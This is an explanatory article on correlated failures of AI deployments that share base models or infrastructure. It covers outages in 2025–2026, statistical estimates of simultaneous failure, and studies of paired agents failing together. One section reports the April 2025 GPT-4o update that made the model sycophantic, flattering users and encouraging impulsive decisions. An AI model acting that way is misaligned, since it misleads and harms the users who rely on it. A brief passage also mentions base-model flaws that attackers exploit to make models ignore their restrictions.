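# Correlated AI failures across many deployments and the limits of incident response

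## What correlated failure means and how incidents are handled

Correlated failure is the tendency of separate systems to fail together more often than they would by chance. Engineers have long studied it in nuclear plants and computer networks. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence (AI) because many organisations now use systems built on the same few models.

A *base model* is a large general model on which firms build many products, with or without further training. A *deployment* is one organisation's use of an AI system for one job, so a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes and answer billing questions has two deployments. A *fault* is a defect, such as a bad line of code or a mislabelled batch of training data. A *failure* is what users experience when the service stops doing what they need. A fault can exist for months without causing a failure, or it can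 cause thousands in a morning. An *incident* is a failure, or the threat of one, that somebody has to deal with.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure". A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of them can spread to every application that depends on it. Changing supplier may not help much, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Fixing a model already in use is also difficult, because repairs disrupt operations and the measures available at that point have limited effect. The passage synthesises other researchers' work and describes a mechanism, but it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. The first edition, the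 *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed the lack of research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure among its main findings on the subject.

Legal scholars discuss much of this as systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, take the idea from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than individual parts of it. They distinguish the risk posed by one widely adopted model from the risk that several models fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Correlated failure doesn't require a whole system to break down. If fifty chatbots go down together for an hour, their failures are correlated even if no institution collapses.

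### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Suppose a company releases a faulty update to its base model overnight. The next day, AI assistants built on that model at a bank, a hospital and a school district all misread dates. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several deployments fail because of a shared fault or trigger and none of them causes another to fail.

Or perhaps the bank and the hospital use one provider and the school district uses another. When the first provider goes down, its customers' software switches to the second, which cannot handle the extra load. The school district loses its assistant even though it never dealt with the first provider. This is a *cascade*, in which one failure causes the next.

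The failures may also have coincided by chance. Perhaps the bank let a security certificate expire, a builder cut the hospital's cable, and someone in the school district changed a setting. With enough deployments, such coincidences happen every day.

In the first hour, the three situations can look identical from outside, but they need different responses. In a common-cause failure, one repair at the source will end the fault, though its effects may persist. In a cascade, speed and order matter more, because cutting the link early may save the second provider, while repairing the first may be too late to help. Coincident failures need separate repairs, and responders waste any time they spend looking for a link between them. Real events can also mix the types, as when a shared fault takes out several services and their users overload the rest by switching to them.

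The term common-cause failure comes to AI from older fields of engineering, where its meaning was also unsettled. The technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures*, from the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition, although such failures had occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on spare components for reliability. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, keeps a database of them with the Idaho National Laboratory. Its first criterion is that two or more components have failed, have become degraded, or have a deficiency that would make them fail when needed. Including such deficiencies is useful for AI, because a weakness common to fifty deployments then counts before anything has visibly gone wrong. The comparison is limited because a power plant's spare pumps belong to one operator, who can inspect them all, while AI deployments belong to many organisations,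 which may not know that they share anything.

### What happens to plans that assume independence

Two events are *independent* when the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. Backup, insurance and emergency response all depend on independence, usually without anyone saying so, and a small worked example shows how much.

If fifty deployments each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail on a given day is C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50−*k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* deployments out of fifty. Adding up the terms from *k* = 5 to *k* = 50 shows that at least five deployments fail together on about 0.015% of days.

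A *common shock* is a rare event that makes every deployment in a group fail at once. If we add one on 0.5% of days, each deployment's failure rate *q* on all other days must fall to about 0.5% to keep its total at 1%, because 0.005 + 0.995*q* = 0.01. Anyone who looks at a single deployment sees no change.

| | Independent failures | With a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given deployment fails | 1% | 1% |
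| Average failures per day, all fifty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days without any failure | 61% | 77% |
| Days with five or more failures | 0.015% (once in about 19 years) | 0.5% (once in about 200 days) |
| Days on which all fifty fail | never, for practical purposes | 0.5% (once in about 200 days) |

Suppose an organisation runs one of these deployments and keeps another as a backup. If failures were independent, both would be down on one day in 10,000. With the shock, both are down about once in 200 days, and the backup is also down on half of the days when it is needed. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Common cause failures* describes this effect as a direct attack on the benefits of redundancy, and as one reason a classical reliability model may dangerously underestimate risk.

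A response team that can handle four failures a day would fall short once in nineteen years in the first case and nearly twice a year in the second, when it would have forty-six more failures than it could handle. These figures don't account for how long each repair takes or how a queue builds up.

The shock is treacherous because it rarely appears in ordinary experience. A ninety-day record has a 64% chance of containing no shock. Such a record would show about one failure every four days across the fifty deployments, half the true average, and a manager could reasonably conclude that things were going well. Average failure rates do not measure how often systems fail together, so statisticians measure dependence separately from each system's failure rate. The example is simplified, since the 0.5% figure is an assumption and a real shock would probably not affect all fifty deployments.

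Correlated failures are also a problem for insurers, which collect premiums from many customers and expect few to claim in any one year. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once, Tom's Hardware reported. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic", partly through greater reliance on vendors. According to The Decoder, the insurer WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that results from the use of AI in any form. Insurers have a commercial interest in narrow cover, so their caution doesn't show how correlated AI losses are, though it does indicate that they are unwilling to assume the losses will be independent.

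### Which failures people notice

AI systems fail in at least four ways, and some kinds of failure take much longer to notice than others. The example treats all failures alike and assumes that someone notices them the same day.

A deployment may give *no service*. Requests time out or return an error, and users notice within minutes. This is the easiest failure to count, so it is probably what most people picture when they think of an AI incident.

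*Wrong output* is much harder to detect. The system keeps answering fluently and at normal speed, but its answers are worse than before. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic, began to report degraded or inconsistent responses. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like normal variation but came from three bugs that degraded the output only intermittently. Because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway, a single customer has little chance of telling a modest decline from normal variation.

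Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes that affected the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products. The company had resolved all three by April 20, 2026. In the weeks before this admission, it had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. The changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model directly, so deployments that share a base model do not necessarily share every fault. Both episodes come from one company that chose to publish its findings, and they don't show how often other providers' models get worse without anyone confirming it.

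An *unsafe action* is possible when the system is an agent, meaning it can send payments, change files or operate other software. People notice some unsafe actions at once, such as the deletion of a database, but others go unnoticed until an accountant or a customer finds the result. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done.

Finally, a deployment may have *a flaw open to attack*, such as a phrasing that makes the model ignore its restrictions. The deployment works as usual, and the flaw goes unnoticed until a researcher reports it or an attacker uses it. If the flaw is in the base model, the attacker can try the same method on every deployment built on that model, and so has some control over how many fail on the same day. In the other three cases, the timing is mostly accidental.

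### From detection to learning

The standard American guidance on handling incidents comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version described a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and response usually took a day or two. In the current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) observe that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They divide incident response into detecting, responding and recovering, with improvements made throughout.

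The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, which it defines largely as threats to information or information systems "without lawful authority", or as breaches of law or security policy. A provider that degrades its own model with a faulty update may have caused neither, even if fifty hospitals receive wrong summaries as a result. The guide's stages for handling incidents apply reasonably well to AI, but it is less clear that security teams, whose responsibilities follow the definition, would treat such a case as theirs.

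It helps to split the response to an AI incident into five stages (detect, diagnose, contain, restore, learn) and ask who does the work in each. *Detection* is the job of both the provider and its customers. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may spot malicious activity sooner than any one customer because it can correlate events across all of them. The same should hold for outages. Customers have some advantage in detecting wrong output, because although the provider can see that a model produced a discharge summary, only the hospital can check it against the patient.

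The provider diagnoses a shared fault once, because only it has the model's internal records and change history. Each site still has to work out whether its own problem comes from that fault or a local one, and which of its decisions relied on the bad output.

The two levels differ most visibly in *containment*. A provider can roll back a model, restrict it or revoke access to it, whereas a deployer can only switch off its own application and disconnect the systems attached to it. The provider's measures are fast and reach everyone, but withdrawing a model because it gives some customers wrong answers cuts off every customer, including those whose deployments worked well. Measures taken at each deployment are more targeted but slower. For a compromised agent, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agentic AI, recommends revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing connections, freezing its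 task queue and preserving its logs and memory as evidence. Someone has to do this wherever the agent runs. Nelson and colleagues advise customers to settle in the contract what a provider may do on their behalf, including whether it may shut off a service immediately. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for coordinated response playbooks fitted to AI supply chains, which the experts they consulted ranked third among security priorities for cost-effectiveness.

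To *restore* service, the provider repairs the fault once. In the 2025 episode, Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations for each, and it closed the incident on September 17 (*Model output quality*, 2025). No customer had to take part in the repair. But customers may still have work to do after the provider closes an incident. A clinic that filed wrong summaries has to find and correct them, a bank has to reverse payments and reconsider refusals, and both may have to inform the people affected. This work grows with the number of affected sites and the time the fault went unnoticed, so a silent failure of three weeks may take far more labour to clean up than a total outage of three hours. The provider's engineers can do little of this work, because they know neither the records nor the people.

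The provider and the sites again share responsibility for *learning*. The provider can publish an account of the causes and turn the incident into a test that every later version must pass. *SoK* recommends such tests, along with regular rehearsals. A site can learn things that the provider cannot, for instance that its staff had stopped checking the output or that its manual procedure no longer worked. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share such lessons as soon as they identify them, rather than after recovery. The case for this is stronger than usual in a common-cause failure, because the first site to understand the problem may be able to spare the others most of the damage.

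## Shared data centres, clouds and networks

A site can warn others about a common-cause failure only if it knows who shares the dependency, which is often hard to find out when the dependency is infrastructure. Two hospitals may buy assistants from competing vendors that use competing base models, while the developers of those models rent chips in the same data centre. Neither hospital has a contract with the data centre's owner, and probably neither has heard of that company.

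### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to summarise a patient's notes. The software first gets the address of the server it needs from the *domain name system* (DNS). The request then usually passes through a *content delivery network* (CDN), a worldwide set of servers that filters out attacks and forwards genuine traffic. Cloudflare runs one of the largest. The request next reaches a *cloud region*, a group of data centres in one area where a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft rents out computers. There the vendor's software checks the nurse's login, fetches the notes and writes the prompt.

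The prompt then travels to the model provider, often through a second CDN and a second cloud region, where the provider checks the vendor's account and picks a machine. It finally reaches the specialised chips that run the model. These chips sit in a data centre that the provider may own or rent, and they stop if the power or cooling fails.

| Stage | What happens there | How products of rival companies meet |
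|---|---|---|
| DNS and CDN | Finding the server, filtering and forwarding traffic | One CDN carries the traffic of competing chatbots |
| Cloud region | Logins, customer data, the software around the model | Competing products use the same region's databases and login services |
| Model servers | The model produces the answer | Competing developers rent chips from one owner, or from each other |
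| Power and cooling | Keeping the chips running | Every tenant of the site depends on the same supply |

*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) advises companies to map this whole chain for each important use before counting two models as independent. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because suppliers don't always name their own suppliers. During an outage in July 2026, OpenAI told customers it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider", which BTW Media noted it had not named.

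### Cloud and network outages in 2025 and 2026

Recent outages have started at almost every stage of the path. Tauschek summarises the large cloud failures of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published short reports on several outages in 2026.

In June 2025 Google distributed an update to its usage limits that contained blank fields. The update reached Google's regions around the world within seconds and triggered a software defect in the layer that controls access to many Google services. Cloudflare, a separate company, then lost several products because one of its data stores relied on outside storage that failed along with Google Cloud, though its core CDN kept working. As Tauschek writes, buying from two vendors "hadn't created two independent failure domains", so a customer who had bought from both companies for safety could still have lost services at both.

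The AWS outage of October 2025 began in the company's Northern Virginia region. Two automated processes interfered with each other's timing and left a widely used database without an address, so software that needed the database could not find it. The failure spread to login services, the systems that distribute traffic and the launch of new servers. Backlogs kept some of these from recovering even after the database was back. The outage also disrupted ChatGPT, though nothing was wrong with OpenAI's models. In the terms of the previous section, this was a common-cause failure for the customers and a cascade inside AWS.

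A month later Cloudflare sent an oversized file to its entire network, and its traffic-handling software failed wherever the file arrived. The main disruption lasted just over three hours. Having servers in many countries gives a company good protection against a fire or a flood in one of them, but very little against its own faulty update, as an update from the security firm CrowdStrike had shown in 2024.

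OpenAI (2026) traces its errors on July 23, 2026, to a supplier's failed network maintenance, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second disruption, possibly because the sudden return of genuine users resembled an attack. According to BTW Media, OpenAI opened its public incident at 15:36 UTC, 52 minutes after the errors began. Customers who noticed the errors immediately could have spent that time looking for a fault in their own systems.

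Model providers also disrupt their own services. Two days later, an OpenAI configuration update was incompatible with software already in use, so the company's systems could not retrieve essential user data. Engineers reversed the update, but a bug in the deployment system let an automatic process reapply it, according to OpenAI (2026). In March, slow network links within Anthropic's serving system had caused errors in two Claude models until engineers moved the work to healthy machines, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

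| Date | Where the fault lay | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google Cloud, then Cloudflare | About 3 hours at Google, 2 hours 28 minutes at Cloudflare | Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models |
| October 2025 | AWS, one region | More than 14 hours | ChatGPT, among many other services |
| March 26–27, 2026 | Anthropic's internal network | Nearly 10 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
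| July 23, 2026 | A supplier's network, one region | 6 hours 42 minutes, with a partial recovery between | ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and OpenAI's API |
| July 25, 2026 | OpenAI's configuration | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API |

An internal fault, such as those of March 26 and July 25, can disable every deployment that runs on one provider's models, but it cannot directly affect deployments that run on a competitor's. The other incidents could in principle have affected several AI companies at once. It is harder to establish how many they did affect, because each company reports on its own products and has little reason to list its suppliers' other customers.

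### How retries and failover overload the providers that still work

An outage at one provider can also spread through its customers to a rival that shares none of its infrastructure. When a request fails, most software sends it again (a *retry*), and some software then switches to another provider (*failover*). Both are sensible for a single customer but can do harm when thousands of customers use them in the same minute.

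Imagine three providers that each receive 100 requests a second and can answer 130. One of them fails, and its customers divide evenly between the other two. Each survivor now receives 150 requests a second and has to turn away 20. If the customers' software retries every failed request up to three times, the retries add to the load, so more attempts fail and cause further retries. With *f* as the share of attempts that fail, the two quantities settle where

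load = 150 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³) and *f* = 1 − 130/load.

Solving for the load gives about 330 attempts a second, of which some 60% fail. The provider still answers 130 requests a second, but about six requests in ten now meet at least one error, and the shortfall looks to its engineers like 200 requests a second when it is really 20. Real systems may do worse, because rejecting a request also takes some computing power, and a request that times out halfway wastes the chip time it used.

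The example has none of the usual safeguards. Providers cap how much each customer may send, and well-designed software waits longer after each failed attempt or stops trying for a while. Many customers also can't easily switch because they have no account with a second provider or have never tested their prompts on its models. Tauschek presents overload through failover as a possibility and doesn't cite a measured case among AI companies.

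Agents probably make the problem worse, because one failed request can lose several minutes of work across a series of tools, rather than the single answer lost in a chat. The agent may already have made some changes by then. Starting again repeats all the requests that led up to the failure, and it may also repeat a payment or an email.

A backlog of work can cause further problems when it all starts at once. OpenAI (2026) reports that on March 4, 2026, one of its internal scheduling systems ran a large batch of waiting infrastructure actions simultaneously, which reduced the capacity available to its models for about half an hour. Many customers retrying at once when a provider comes back online can have much the same effect, though customer retries were not involved in this incident.

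### The outages of September 3, 2026

On Thursday, September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems within about eighty minutes of one another. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI (still called xAI in some reports), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of the US West Coast.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
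|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | Fix at about 15:17, further errors until 16:55 | A routing error, for the first period |
| Gemini (Google) | About 14:45, unconfirmed | About 15:15, unconfirmed | None; Google reported no incident |

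The stated causes come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Xinhua describes two periods of errors at OpenAI, whereas Tauschek treats them as one incident. The two periods may have overlapped, because a copy of OpenAI's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) has an entry that opened at 14:58, before the first fix. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its incident record.

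The first reports contained little information about causes. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, relied on Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, which show which product has stopped working but not why. Some outlets described a single outage across four providers. Reporters then checked the companies whose failures had caused widespread outages in 2025. Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major incident at the time of the AI outages, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

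They were reasonable suspects, but this search could not have found a shared data centre. A cloud company's status page covers its own products, and no public page lists which AI developer rents from which. CircleID allowed for a dependency that no status page showed. The order of events was also unclear, as the same article called Grok the earliest confirmed failure but put the start of Claude's errors seven minutes earlier. Companies estimate such times or enter them by hand, so a gap of a few minutes is weak evidence of which service failed first.

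Later that day, SpaceXAI apologised for the outage in Memphis, including to its affected "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). The company didn't name them, but Anthropic was already known to be a tenant. It had announced a deal with SpaceX to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rent was $1.25 billion a month and that SpaceX had let the site after struggling with delays and mismatched chips while trying to connect it to its other data centres. Anthropic was therefore running Claude on chips that belonged to the owner of a competing chatbot.

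A more specific explanation came about a week after the outage. Construction work had accidentally hit a power line that fed the Memphis site, according to 杨's article *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. People familiar with SpaceX's first two data centres said the sites had opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster of chips. 杨 also reports that SpaceX named Anthropic and Google among the affected customers, which goes further than the apology did.

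The Claude and Grok outages likely had a common cause, though Anthropic had not confirmed this in the days after the outage. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rented data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which also owned Grok's developer. Claude's users also saw an error message that means "overloaded", according to IsDown (2026). The sudden loss of a large site could explain that message, but so could a rush of new users. However, if Anthropic had the whole of Colossus 1, Grok must have been running somewhere else, and the fault must have reached more than one of SpaceX's facilities. A damaged power line could do that, but nobody has said publicly which buildings lost power.

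Nothing comparable connects ChatGPT with Memphis. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. The reported failures of Gemini cover almost exactly the same half-hour as that error. People who couldn't reach ChatGPT may have moved to Gemini in large numbers, or the two services may have shared a network problem. Google has not commented, so either explanation is possible. It is also possible that Gemini had no real outage and the complaints came from confused users.

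### Could the overlap have been chance?

If each of the three services were down for 72 hours a year, or 0.82% of the time, and they failed independently, all three would be down together for about 17 seconds a year (0.0082³ of the year). On September 3 the three incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16. At that rate, independent failures would take roughly 270 years to produce that much overlap.

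Seventy-two hours is, if anything, pessimistic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculated from the companies' published figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours and Claude's website for about thirteen over the ninety days to early September. At that rate, they would be down for about 32 and 53 hours a year. Using these figures and 72 hours for Grok, the expected overlap falls to six seconds.

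A coincidence is still possible, because the calculation treats an outage as total and equally likely at any hour. Most incidents are partial. Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's log for September 3 lists the incident as minor, with user reports peaking at 11 an hour, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Claude's as major, with a peak of 185. When three services each fail for some of their users on the same day, it looks to the public like a triple outage. If including partial failures triples each service's total to 216 hours a year, the expected overlap grows by a factor of 3³, or 27, to about eight minutes.

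Faults also cluster in time, because traffic is heaviest during the American working day and engineers make most of their changes then. If every outage fell within the same quarter of the week, the overlap would be 16 times as large as in the simple estimate, even if no outage influenced another. With both corrections, the overlap comes to about two hours a year, enough for a triple outage every few months. That is surely too high, since Walker, writing during the outage, called it unusual for all three services to be down at once. But two plausible corrections raise the estimate from seconds to hours a year, so the simple estimate can't settle the matter. Also, nobody picked these three services in advance. Six large AI services form twenty possible groups of three, and an overlap in any of them would have made the news.

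The likely connection in Memphis changes the calculation again. If one fault took down both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence left to explain is ChatGPT's failure during the same few hours. Suppose ChatGPT's 72 hours of outages a year consist of 36 outages of two hours each. One of them will overlap with a Memphis outage of three and a half hours if it starts within a window of five and a half hours, which has a chance of about 36 × 5.5 / 8,760, or 2%. If outages cluster in the busiest quarter of the week, the chance rises to about 9%. Coincidences this likely are bound to happen occasionally when providers have dozens of outages a year. ChatGPT's failure can therefore be explained without a link to Memphis, although this calculation doesn't rule out that users who had left Claude and Grok helped to cause it.

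## One model behind many products

The outages described so far began in infrastructure such as power supplies, networks and configuration systems. A shared model can also fail while every machine works, and the failure can affect every product that runs on the model because they all use the same weights. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, attributes over 80% of deployments to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

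A fault in a base model can reach products by four main routes. The provider can do the most about a bad update and the least about an error that customers have already built into their own models.

| Route | How fast it spreads | Who probably notices first | Can the provider reverse it centrally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | Over months, as each product launches | Each product's own testers or users | Only partly, because each fine-tuned model needs its own repair |
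| Faulty update | Within hours or days | Users, though the provider's testers may have doubts earlier | Yes, by restoring the previous version |
| Withdrawal of a model | Within minutes | Every customer at once | Yes, unless somebody else ordered the withdrawal |
| Attack that works on every copy | As fast as attackers share and use it | A researcher or an attacker | Yes for models on its own servers, no for downloaded copies |

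### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Training sets the values of a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. A firm that wants its own version usually takes the finished weights and trains them a little further on its own examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. Often it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional ones.

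Suppose a base model tends to misread double negatives, and an insurer fine-tunes it to sort claims. The model learns the insurer's categories, but if the training examples include very few double negatives, nothing corrects the error. The insurer's tests probably resemble its training examples, so they won't reveal it. The provider can correct the base model later, but the insurer then has to repeat the fine-tuning, test the result and release it. If anyone can download the weights, the provider may not know which firms to warn.

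*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) examines whether products for different jobs share the weaknesses of their base model. The researchers, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, fine-tuned each of eight image models for four separate jobs: recognising everyday objects, types of land in satellite pictures, handwritten digits and clothes. They also fine-tuned each of eight language models for four jobs: judging the mood of financial news and of tweets about finance, detecting emotions in tweets, and sorting news by topic. This gave them 64 models, each fine-tuned on a small sample (2,000 images, or 300 texts per category). For every pair of jobs, they calculated how closely the error rates rose and fell together as the base model changed.

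Error rates on the image jobs were correlated. On every image job, models built on two VGG networks made fewer errors than those built on two ResNet networks. Three of the text jobs showed a similar pattern, but sorting news by topic, which has little in common with judging mood, followed it less closely. Li and colleagues published the correlations only as shades on a colour chart, so an insurer can't take a figure from them. Each correlation also rests on just eight base models. With so few, unrelated error rates would produce a correlation of 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

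The results suggest that a weak base model leads to weak products, which matters to an insurer that covers all of them. But the results are based on average error rates, which don't show how often the products fail together.

### Two agents on the same model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) counted how often both AI agents in a pair failed the same task. Each task had fixed rules that each agent's output had to satisfy. Ordinary code checked the rules, so no other model's mistakes could distort the scores. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights from the French company Mistral. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model or Google's Gemma 3. In the main experiment, the first agent handed its work to the second, and each pairing completed 6,000 tasks.

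When both agents ran on Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the link with an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On the 2,366 missions that the first agent failed, the second failed 2,177 and passed 189, so its odds of failing were about 11.5 to 1. On the 3,634 missions that the first agent passed, the second failed 52 and passed 3,582, which makes its odds of failing about 1 to 69. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

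(2,177 / 189) ÷ (52 / 3,582) ≈ 793

A standard correction, which keeps the formula usable when a count is zero, lowers this ratio to 784. A ratio of 1 would mean the two agents' failures were unrelated.

The simpler overlap percentage can mislead when one agent is much worse than the other. The smaller Mistral model failed alone on 757 missions, against Gemma's 225, which diluted its overlap percentage to 73.6%, compared with 79.5% for Gemma. The percentages alone therefore make it look as if using a model from a second company made shared failures more likely. The odds ratio largely avoids this problem.

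Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other arrangements. In one, two agents worked in parallel and a program merged their results. In the other, three agents worked separately and a program required two of them to succeed. Converted from the logarithms in which the paper gives most of its results, the odds ratios are:

| Arrangement | Same model | Different models, same company | Different companies |
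|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 784 | 131 | 107 |
| Parallel | about 155 | about 30 | 18.5 |
| Two of three | 142 | about 42 | about 26 |

The handoff figures alone could have another explanation, because a second agent that receives the first agent's mistake may fail whatever model it runs on. In the parallel arrangement, both agents received the mission directly and neither saw the other's output, so no error could pass between them. Yet the odds ratio for two copies of one model was still about 155. Passed-on errors may well help explain why the handoff figures are so much higher.

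Two agents with nothing in common can also both fail a mission simply because it is hard. This probably accounts for part of the 18.5 between different companies' models, along with errors that such models share for other reasons. Difficulty can't easily explain the difference between 18.5 and 155, because only the second agent's model changed. In the three-agent arrangement, two agents ran on Mistral Small throughout, and the link between them hardly changed when the researchers replaced the third agent's model. The type of task or the time of day is therefore unlikely to have caused the differences.

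Once the models differed, also changing the company had no consistent effect. That result rests on one substitute model from each company, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The evidence that sharing a model matters is much stronger, because the effect appeared in all three arrangements.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary deployments. The models were small and failed on more than a third of missions. The researchers also set the agents to vary their answers very little between attempts, which probably made two copies more alike. Above all, both agents worked on the same mission, whereas a bank's assistant and a hospital's assistant receive different requests. The figures apply best to an organisation that uses one copy of a model to check another, or to many firms receiving the same kind of input on the same day. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed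 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe how agents built on similar models share vulnerabilities to the same inputs, which they call *monoculture collapse*.

### An update that reaches everyone

Customers' software specifies a model by name. Some names refer to a fixed version, and others refer to whichever version is current. When a provider replaces the current version, every customer using the second kind of name gets the new behaviour with its next request, unless the provider releases the update in stages. In a public chatbot, the provider usually chooses the version for everyone.

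In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several scoring signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

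OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed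 odd answers had no obvious reason to suspect a new version.

Trout and colleagues cite the case as an example of dependence on a few providers, and write that OpenAI "knowingly" made the model more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of several changes. It did knowingly overrule its testers' doubts, but its account doesn't support the claim that it knowingly made the model more flattering. The case also involves one product with a vast number of users, so it is only indirect evidence of how a fault would spread through different companies' products.

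The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 lasted much longer than five days. Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and engineers fixed it on April 10. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt code quality, and it removed the instruction four days later. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its tests or its staff's own use of the tool, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered.

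In this case too, users noticed before the provider could confirm anything. Such reports are most useful when somebody combines them. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 6%. A clinic that checks 200 answers a day would expect 12 errors instead of 10, but its daily count ordinarily varies by about three either way. A thousand such clinics together would expect 12,000 errors instead of 10,000, a difference roughly twenty times the ordinary variation in their total. Together they could be sure within a day of a problem that no clinic could be sure of alone. After Claude's output deteriorated the previous summer, Anthropic said detailed user reports had helped it find the bugs, one of which had been active for a month.

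### Withdrawal and attacks

A provider can also disable products by withdrawing the model they run on. Requests for the model then return an error, or the customer's software switches to another model, which may interpret the same prompts differently. Providers usually announce retirements in advance, but Trout and colleagues point out that retiring a popular model can change the risks of many businesses at once.

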